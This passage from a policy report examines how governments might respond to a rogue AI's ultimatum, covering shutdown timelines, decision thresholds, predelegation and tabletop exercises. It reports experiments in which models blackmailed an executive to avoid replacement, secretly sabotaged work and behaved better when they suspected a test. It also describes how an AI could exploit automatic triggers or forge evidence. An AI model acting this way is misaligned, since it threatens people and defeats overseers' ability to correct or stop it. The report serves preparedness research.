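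The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, not counting staff time or the costs of hospitals run by other organisations. That is far more than the ransom, but paying would not have saved most of it. The HSE got the key for free and still needed four months and a great deal of new equipment to recover. In the rule above, H should therefore include only the harm that complying could prevent, not damage already done or repairs that would be needed anyway.

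Ireland was also lucky to get the key. PwC thought that without it the recovery would very probably have taken much longer, with significant loss of data. Ministers who refuse an AI's demands should plan as if no key will arrive.

### Britain's ban on ransom payments

British government departments are already banned from paying ransoms to cybercriminals, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. On 3 December 2026 the government said it would extend the ban to the rest of the public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the extension will be part of the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government has given no timetable and has not explained how it would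 enforce the ban.

The ban is meant to stop criminals attacking organisations that cannot pay, but many specialists doubt that it will. At a workshop held by the defence think tank RUSI in early 2025, some participants noted that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) adds that attackers might move on to private companies outside the ban. James Neilson, of the security company OPSWAT, warned that the ban could turn desperate victims into criminals.

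If an AI demanded a ransom from a hospital, a ban would mean the manager could not lawfully pay and would have a good reason to call the government instead. But the policy is about ransom payments, and an AI might ask for computing power or for the government to cancel a shutdown. The announcement does not mention such demands, so ministers would still need a policy on concessions other than money. It also does not mention any exemption for threats to life.

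Private companies outside the ban could still pay ransoms. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities about any payment, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. In July 2025 the UK government proposed that companies give notice before paying, but the December announcement left this out. Advance notice would be useful in a rogue AI emergency, because an AI could spend a ransom on rented computers within minutes.

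### Where the comparison with people fails

Police negotiators often benefit from delay, because hostage-takers become tired and hungry and may start to trust the person they are talking to. An AI needs no sleep and could hold hundreds of conversations at once, while the officials answering it worked in shifts.

An AI may also run as many copies, and a promise from one might not bind the others. Pauly argues that a target has to believe it is bargaining with someone who controls the punishment. A digital signature would not prove that one copy controls the others, since every copy might hold the same key. Officials could ask the AI to pause all its attacks at an agreed minute. If they all paused, that would be fairly good evidence of control over the copies taking part, but not over any dormant ones.

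A rogue AI may also have less reason than a ransomware gang to keep its promises. Gangs have a business reason to keep theirs, because future victims will not pay a gang that cheats. Victims are already reluctant to pay, and fewer than 30% did so in 2025, according to figures from the research company Chainalysis quoted by Help Net Security. An AI that planned to make only one demand would have no future victims to reassure. It could build some trust by keeping small promises first, such as releasing one hospital's computers on time, but an AI that meant to cheat later could do the same.

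Jenkins thought arrest was the most effective measure against kidnappers, but it does not apply directly to an AI, which arrest does not threaten. Deleting the AI would prevent further threats, but it might have made the first threat to avoid being deleted. A government could instead offer to keep the model's weights in secure offline storage. This would cost little and would not strengthen the AI as long as the storage was secure. The AI would have to believe the offer, so Schelling's point about promises would apply to the government as well.

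### Evidence that AI models make threats

Experiments have shown AI models making threats with all the parts of an ultimatum. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 leading models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it that afternoon. In the main version, the researchers had told the model to serve American interests, which the company was about to abandon. They did not tell the models to blackmail anyone.

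In an experiment, Claude Opus 4 wrote to an executive who planned to delete it at 5 p.m. It threatened to send details of his affair to his wife and the board unless he cancelled the deletion, and promised to keep the affair secret if he did. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with a threat of replacement only |
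|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 37% of the time when told not to use personal affairs as leverage, down from 96% without that instruction.

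The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers adjusted the story to make blackmail more likely, and they ruled out alternatives by implying that honest persuasion had failed and that the rest of the board could not be reached. A real office would offer more choices. The experiments therefore show that models could write an ultimatum and would sometimes send one, but the percentages do not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

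Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on the same test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026). In a longer account with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original behaviour largely to gaps in safety training. Earlier training had consisted mostly of conversations, with little about acting through tools such as email. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do.

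Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas, worked just as well and did more to improve behaviour in other tests.

A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can hide misbehaviour without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

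In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in simulated jobs and found other failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Only one other model did anything covert, and only once. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates can't be used to rank the models either.

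They also describe a case outside the laboratory, with a real person as the target. A volunteer who helped maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent set no deadline, and the stakes were small.

A government facing an ultimatum might try to estimate k by running a copy of the same model on a sealed computer and checking whether it keeps its promises. The result could be too favourable, because the copy may behave better if it concludes that it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested and 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real. A sealed copy would also lack whatever the escaped model had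 learned since getting out.

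## Deciding in hours or minutes

If an AI gave the British government six hours to meet a demand and ministers decided to shut it down, they might miss the deadline. At the pace of recent emergencies, the shutdown would take effect several hours late, even if officials did much of the work at the same time. With preparation, they could probably finish in time, but ministers would still have to decide with little evidence, as nuclear commanders have had to do in minutes.

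### A time budget for six hours

The closest thing to a timed AI shutdown took place on Friday 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had told officials the night before that it had found a way round the models' safeguards, though neither model had gone rogue. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source at Anthropic, reported that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic asked what the threat was and kept them running. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. The shutdown took about nine hours, even though Anthropic controlled the models throughout and neither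 resisted.

The budget below uses those times where it can. The right-hand column assumes that officials and the data centre's operator have prepared and practised.

| Step | Ordinary pace | Basis | With preparation (all assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the sender and the threat | 2 h | Assumption | 2 h |
| Convene ministers | 1 h 30 min | Assumption | 1 h |
| Get first scientific advice | 4 h | Shortest notice officials plan for before a first SAGE meeting | 1 h, for an oral briefing |
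| Get legal clearance | 4 h 20 min | Anthropic case, from telephone call to letter | 1 h, with an order already drafted |
| Decide and send the order | 30 min | Assumption | 30 min |
| Carry out the shutdown | 4 h 40 min | Anthropic case, from letter to loss of access | 2 h |
| **Total, one step at a time** | **17 h** | | **7 h 30 min** |
| **Total, first four steps together** | **9 h 30 min** | | **4 h 30 min** |

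The first four steps can all start when the ultimatum arrives. Lawyers can draft an order leaving the data centre's name blank, and the chief scientific adviser can telephone experts while ministers travel. The decision can be made only when all four steps are finished, and the shutdown can start only after that. On these figures, the government would meet the deadline only if it both prepared in advance and carried out the first four steps at the same time.

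Carrying out the shutdown is the main obstacle to meeting the six-hour deadline. If it takes 4 hours 40 minutes, the order has to go out within 80 minutes of the ultimatum, before officials have finished verifying the threat. Even if everything else were prepared in advance, the response would take 7 hours 10 minutes. Legal clearance at its ordinary pace would be nearly as slow, stretching an otherwise prepared response to 6 hours 50 minutes. In Britain, lawyers might also have to draft emergency regulations first.

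Some of the assumptions are optimistic. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it, so two hours for verification would be quick. In the government's sample timetable for the second day of a crisis, ministers meet after seven hours, when this deadline would already have passed. But the times from the Anthropic case include a good deal of arguing, and a willing company with a clear order could move faster. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

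A shutdown could also take much longer. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines. The model's developer has no control over the resulting agent, which gives the firm false logs while it breaks into hospitals and utilities. If the data centre's operator refused to act, officials would need a court order. If they cut the grid supply instead, backup power might keep the machines running, as it did on two recent occasions when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut an AI's power, and that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

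A much larger set of cases supports the second point. In Perez's study, two language models from different laboratories classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but did not, the usual obstacle was technical, whereas for economic and social harms it was more often a lack of legal authority. These percentages are rough because they depend on the models' judgement of what would have been possible. Still, they suggest that a government preparing for a rogue agent should put at least as much effort into the technical means of stopping it as into the legal authority to do so.

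Officials could save the most time by asking the operator to get ready while ministers are still deciding. Engineers could find the right machines, move hospitals' services elsewhere and stand by the generators, so that the final order takes minutes to carry out. The UK government's crisis manual already lets the senior official running the response make interim decisions between ministers' meetings. That official could make this request, and should do so by telephone in case the AI is watching the network.

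Working backwards from the deadline would also help. According to the prepared figures, an order sent more than four hours after the ultimatum would be too late. If ministers know this from the start, they can see how long they can wait for better evidence.

### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Suppose a shutdown would cost £5 billion, and an attack that nobody stopped would do £100 billion of damage. Shutting the AI down now would prevent 80% of that damage. Officials could run a two-hour test first to show for certain whether the threat is real, but a shutdown after the test would prevent only 60%.

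Call the probability that the threat is real *p*. If ministers act now, they pay £5 billion for the shutdown either way, and lose another £20 billion if the threat is real. Their expected loss, in billions of pounds, is 5 + 20*p*. If they wait and the threat is false, they lose nothing. If it is real, they pay the £5 billion for the shutdown and suffer £40 billion of damage, so the expected loss from waiting is 45*p*.

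| Chance that the threat is real | Expected loss from acting now | Expected loss from testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £7 billion | £4.5 billion |
| 20% | £9 billion | £9 billion |
| 40% | £13 billion | £18 billion |

Acting is better than waiting only if the probability is above 20%. This threshold is the cost of the shutdown divided by the sum of that cost and the extra damage from waiting, which here is 5 ÷ (5 + 20).

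If the AI acted faster, a lower probability would justify acting before the test. If a shutdown after the test averted only 40% of the damage, waiting would add £40 billion in damage, and ministers should act at any probability above about 11%. "Highly unlikely" can mean as much as 20% on the intelligence analysts' scale, so an adviser who says a threat is "highly unlikely" to be real may be describing a good case for an immediate shutdown, although hardly anyone in the room would understand it that way.

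Tests are seldom conclusive. Suppose this one detects a real threat 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. If the threat is real, ministers who follow the test lose £45 billion when it works and the full £100 billion when it fails, an average of £56 billion. If there is no threat, they waste an average of £0.5 billion on unnecessary shutdowns. The probability above which ministers should act without waiting for the test therefore falls from 20% to about 13%. At a probability of 15%, for example, acting now has an expected loss of £8 billion. Waiting for a conclusive test would reduce that to £6.75 billion, but waiting for the imperfect one would raise it to about £8.8 billion, so ministers should act now if only the imperfect test is available.

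The worst test result for ministers is an inconclusive one. At the start, if no useful test is available, a shutdown is worthwhile if the threat has more than about a 6% chance of being real. After two wasted hours, a shutdown averts less damage, so the threshold rises to about 8%. If the chance is 7%, ministers should have ordered a shutdown at the start, but after the delay it is no longer worthwhile. They may be tempted to order another test and lose more time. They can guard against this by agreeing, before the first test starts, what they will do if the result is unclear.

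The probability is the least reliable number in this calculation, because nobody has a record of past ultimatums to estimate it from. Whoever supplies it will rely on judgement, under severe time pressure.

### Judgement under pressure

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about their decisions at fires. They usually recognised the kind of fire, thought of one thing to do, imagined how it would go, and did it unless they foresaw a problem. Klein had expected them to compare a couple of options, but they seldom did.

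Later experiments with chess players partly support this kind of quick judgement. In a 1988 study by Klein and two colleagues, the quality of play fell less for masters than for weaker players when they played speed chess. But in 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that even grandmasters made more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones.

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, worked with Klein to find out when experts' intuition can be trusted. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that the environment must be regular enough to predict and that the expert must have a chance to learn its regularities. Fire commanders see many fires and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has that experience with a rogue AI, and an AI that changed its behaviour in response to officials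 would be hard to learn from. A minister's strong feeling that the AI was bluffing would therefore be very weak evidence.

The same test can show whose instincts are useful. An engineer who has restarted the same data centre fifty times probably has a good sense of how long a shutdown will take. Ministers can rely on that engineer's quick estimate without giving special weight to their opinion about the AI's goals.

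In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described "groupthink", in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining their plan. His best-known example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Several of President Kennedy's advisers had doubts but did not press them. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, Kennedy sometimes stayed away from meetings so that his advisers would argue more freely.

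The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, which made it easy to find the pattern he expected. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leader encouraged discussion, but how close the members were made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed historical cases in 1992 and found that poor procedures predicted groupthink, while closeness and outside threat did not.

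This is fairly good news for COBR, since its chair can change the procedure in a minute but cannot do anything about the threat. The chair could have ministers write down their estimates before anyone speaks, as the scientific advisers should, and then give his or her own view last. This would take perhaps five of the 30 minutes allotted.

### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear commanders have had even less time. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, heard that a warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. It was a false alarm. Odom later said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

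A more serious alarm followed on 9 November, when computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack. Unredacted's *False warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. Odom called the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that some 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for confirmation before calling Carter. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. In a third, just before Brzezinski was going to call the president, Odom said that other warning systems had detected nothing.

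Someone had loaded a training exercise into a NORAD computer. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who had access to the wrong machine. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president before leaders decided against retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the decision came six minutes after that response.

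On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Relations were so tense that Soviet leaders saw a NATO exercise that November as possible cover for an attack. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

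In both years, people found the error by checking a second, independent source. Officials facing an AI's ultimatum could likewise compare the developer's logs with a network operator's traffic records, or send someone to look at the pumps the AI claims to control. Such a check can take minutes, but it works only if the AI has not tampered with both sources.

Petrov also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the warning did not fit. This method would be harder to copy because officials have no comparable picture of a rogue AI's first move. A small disruption at one substation could be a malfunction, a criminal's experiment or an AI's demonstration of what it could do next.

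These stories can also make waiting look safer than it is. Every warning in them was false, so the people who doubted the warnings were bound to look wise afterwards. If the missiles had been real, the same caution might have left the president unable to respond before they landed.

Even that delay would not necessarily have ended deterrence, because each country had submarines that could survive a first strike and retaliate later. In terms of the earlier calculation, the submarines reduced the extra damage from waiting. Manual controls and offline records similarly give ministers facing a rogue AI more time, without their having to persuade the AI to extend its deadline.

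### Authority given in advance

Governments can also shorten the chain of command through predelegation, which gives a subordinate authority in advance to act under stated conditions. President Eisenhower did this with nuclear weapons, beginning in the mid-1950s with instructions for defending American territory against air attack, according to the National Security Archive. He later supported broader instructions for other nuclear attacks, which commanders could use when they had no time to consult higher authorities or could not reach them. For example, top commanders could respond if the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could find the president.

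The instructions limited what commanders could do. The Atlantic commander's instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, refer to a set procedure for confirming that a nuclear attack had taken place. A 1957 draft in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* allowed commanders to use only the necessary weapons against only the necessary military targets, and required them to report to the president immediately. Presidents accepted almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

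A British version could be much milder. Ministers might authorise a duty official at the NCSC to order a data centre to disconnect one customer's machines for up to six hours. The official would need two independent sources of evidence, would first have to spend 15 minutes trying to reach a minister, and would report the order immediately. If the minister had a lawful power to delegate, this would remove most of the time budgeted for convening ministers and getting legal clearance.

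The main objection to predelegation is that it removes the last person who might notice a mistake, such as the 2001 order to attack a medical helicopter. A rogue AI that knew an official could act alone when ministers were unreachable could also exploit the rule, by jamming their phones and forging evidence to get a rival's data centre or a hospital's computers switched off. Keeping the conditions secret would help, but then the operator receiving the order might not know that it was valid.

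People with the authority to act may still not use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. An official with a new and alarming power might hesitate in the same way, especially if a wrong decision could end their career. Regular drills would help, as would a promise to support officials who follow the rules but turn out to be wrong.

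### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger acts without waiting for anyone to meet or decide. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. These "circuit breakers" stopped trading four times in March 2020. Gruetzemacher cites two other examples, the relays that disconnect parts of an electricity grid when its frequency goes out of range and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings pass a safety limit.

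The simplest triggers for AI would apply to behaviour that should never occur. For example, a rule that paused OpenAI's tests as soon as supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages would have stopped the agents long before they attacked Hugging Face. A trigger can also protect the target without identifying the attacker. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where AI systems could set off a chain of failures.

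The main objection to automatic triggers is that the people or machines they are meant to restrain can learn the threshold. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in early January 2016. As prices approached the limit, traders hurried to sell before trading halted, which pushed prices down faster. The breaker ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. A rogue AI could stay just below a threshold, or deliberately cross it so that the trigger disconnects a hospital.

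False alarms matter more as the response becomes harsher. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for large-scale infrastructure shutdowns, except possibly when people can no longer give the order themselves. He also wants the breakers to fail safe, so that tampering with one disconnects the AI instead of leaving it running. That default is right for a laboratory's test machines, but a hospital's computers need a different one, because an attacker could otherwise shut down the wards just by damaging the breaker.

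### Reversible first steps

Ministers can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice by starting with a step they can undo, such as cutting one data centre's outside connections, slowing a model down, or cancelling the passwords an agent is using. The Department for Work and Pensions took such a step at around 9 p.m. on 26 November, when it shut down all its online services without knowing who was attacking them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. Waiting to find out would have given the attacker at least four more days inside its systems.

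A cheaper step also lowers the threshold in the earlier calculation. If isolating the AI cost £0.5 billion instead of £5 billion and averted just as much damage, ministers should act whenever the threat had more than about a 2% chance of being real. But if they acted on threats that each had a 2% chance of being real, they would have to accept about 49 unnecessary interruptions for every real attack.

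The main objection is that steps which look reversible can be slow to reverse. Once an official has called something a threat to national security, officials are reluctant to take responsibility for restoring it. Anthropic had the technical ability to restore Fable within hours of withdrawing it, but officials had to agree that it was safe, and government testers asked for further fixes. The model returned worldwide only on 1 July, almost three weeks later. By then, cybersecurity experts had told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

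Governments have given this problem little attention. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when it may restart. An order to isolate an AI could expire after six hours unless a minister renewed it, with the evidence needed for restarting agreed in advance. This time limit would reduce the disruption from a false alarm, but an AI that knew about it might avoid attacking until it expired. Officials would therefore need evidence from the machines themselves, not just a few hours without an attack, before letting the order lapse.

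## What simulated AI crises have shown

No government has faced a rogue AI emergency, so the closest evidence on how leaders would behave comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play officials and talk through an invented crisis. In the most detailed published example, players could not settle on a response until they knew who was attacking them. Several governments have rehearsed cyberattacks involving AI, but none appears to have published results from an exercise in which the attacker was a rogue AI.

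### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND ran the same exercise four times with different players over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth was all officials.

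The players acted as the president's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. An expert briefed the players and answered their questions. The players then debated options from their imaginary staff and recommended a course of action to the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

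The options in the first turn included military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems to contain the damage. All four groups wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could do so. They did not know which systems were vulnerable or which to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some players suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles. Players in two sessions worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

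In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped to write up the exercise, concluded in his own study that using such weapons was probably not viable.

### How uncertainty about the attacker shaped the choices

Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also discourage a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

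A wrong guess would therefore be hard to correct. A president who had sent the navy towards Taiwan on the first day could hardly expect Beijing's help a week later. The players also learned the answer in the second turn, while a real government might have to wait longer. The British government had still not named a culprit a week after the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

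Fear of further attacks made players more willing to take aggressive or disruptive action. This is reasonable when delay is harmful, but dangerous if it leads them to strike the wrong country. The players partly solved the problem by looking for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

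Players disagreed most sharply about whether to ask the public for help. Some thought the threat might justify it, perhaps by having civilians destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed this did not reach agreement, although both wanted a plan for talking to the public.

Players did not vote on priorities. RAND's analysts identified three from notes of the discussions:

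- a team that can quickly analyse an AI model and a cyberattack, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts
- critical infrastructure that can survive an attack, with backup systems and secure communications
- a detailed plan, written beforehand, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as they had in the scenario. They put more faith in preparation than in anything the committee could order during the crisis. All four groups also wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to build a similar channel, though nothing suggests that the exercise was the reason.

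### An ambiguous loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works with AI companies and governments, centred its exercise on uncertainty. It ran the simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University conference in Washington. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants heard about its research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.

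The organisers then made the scenario more confusing by adding signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They had to judge whether the intelligence was sound, how to contain the incident, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed.

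RAND's players eventually learned that they faced a rogue AI, but these participants had to act while the number of possible explanations grew, which is probably closer to what ministers would experience on the first day. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. The organisers concluded that existing crisis management may not suit threats this fast and ambiguous.

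In its 2026 paper on loss of control, the Institute for Security and Technology says it ran two exercises to test a suspicion among its advisers that policymakers knew much less about the subject than AI companies did. It concluded there was a "very real knowledge and perception gap". The institute has published no figures on how many people took part, how long they took to decide or what they chose. It has also published no measure of what either side knew, so its conclusion is the organisers' impression, though a believable one.

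### What governments have rehearsed

Britain holds a large national exercise every year, and ministers take part, but neither the 2025 exercise nor the next one is about a rogue AI. Exercise Pegasus, in 2025, simulated a pandemic and involved every government department and thousands of people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Emergencies* (2025). In the speech *everyone has a role to play in building our national resilience*, a minister described chairing COBR during Pegasus. Angela Eagle, the security minister, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that the government would use the next exercise, in 2027, to practise for an attack on the homeland (National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)).

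Britain may have held smaller AI exercises in secret. The Cabinet Office's *Emergencies and Terrorism* (2025) says that governments do not normally publish their exercises unless an inquiry asks for them or publication would help the public to prepare. But ministers have had good opportunities to mention one. Narayan did not mention any exercise in his March 2026 answer to Parliament on loss of control. He spoke about AI agent incidents in October, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* mentions no exercise either.

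Britain's AI Security Institute has, however, helped to test officials in other countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that the Institute developed with RAND Europe and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

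Although these exercises concern misuse, they are the best published evidence of how serving senior officials might respond, and some of the difficulties would also arise with a rogue AI. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also hesitated to act against a company that their government had promoted and funded, because doing so would mean admitting a mistake.

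The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CISA did not disclose what incident it had simulated, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls standard practice. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

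Australia's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) helps organisations rehearse everyday problems, such as misleading AI outputs and unclear accountability, rather than a national emergency. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not treat these scenarios as inevitable. The companies' results would be useful to governments, which might otherwise discover during an emergency that a developer's plan conflicts with their own.

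### The exercises compared

For comparison, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven game sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure.

| Exercise | Time to first decision | Technical advice | Disputes over authority | Public communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Not published | An expert was available, but players thought the government needed more expertise | Players were unsure how to get companies to shut systems down | Two groups wanted a plan but disagreed about the role of civilians |
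| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Not published | Briefing beforehand, then ambiguous intelligence | Participants had conflicting priorities | Not reported |
| RAND Europe and partners | Not published; officials first debated whether it was a crisis | Officials depended on the developer's account of its own model | Reluctance to act against a company the state had backed | Practical advice to those most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence |
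| RAND, Societal Warfare | Not published; players struggled to decide in useful time | State and local officials might not understand the systems involved | Unclear division of work between federal and state officials | Public distrust helped Chinese messages succeed |

None of these exercises shows how quickly a government could act, even where players complained about delay. The players were already in the room with a prepared briefing when the crisis began. A real government would spend much of its first few hours gathering officials and preparing that briefing. Robot Insurgency also jumps forward a week between turns, so it skips the period in which a six-hour deadline would expire. Its agents make no demands, and the published accounts of the other exercises do not mention an ultimatum.

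The most consistent finding across the exercises was that officials lacked a trustworthy source of technical advice independent of the developer. Including company leaders did not necessarily help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which leaders from AI companies sat opposite former senior officials, and the organisers gave AI tools a growing part in the decisions. The company leaders expected the officials to use the tools and act decisively. The officials replied that the companies were the experts and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. In a real emergency, each side could lose hours waiting for the other to take the lead.

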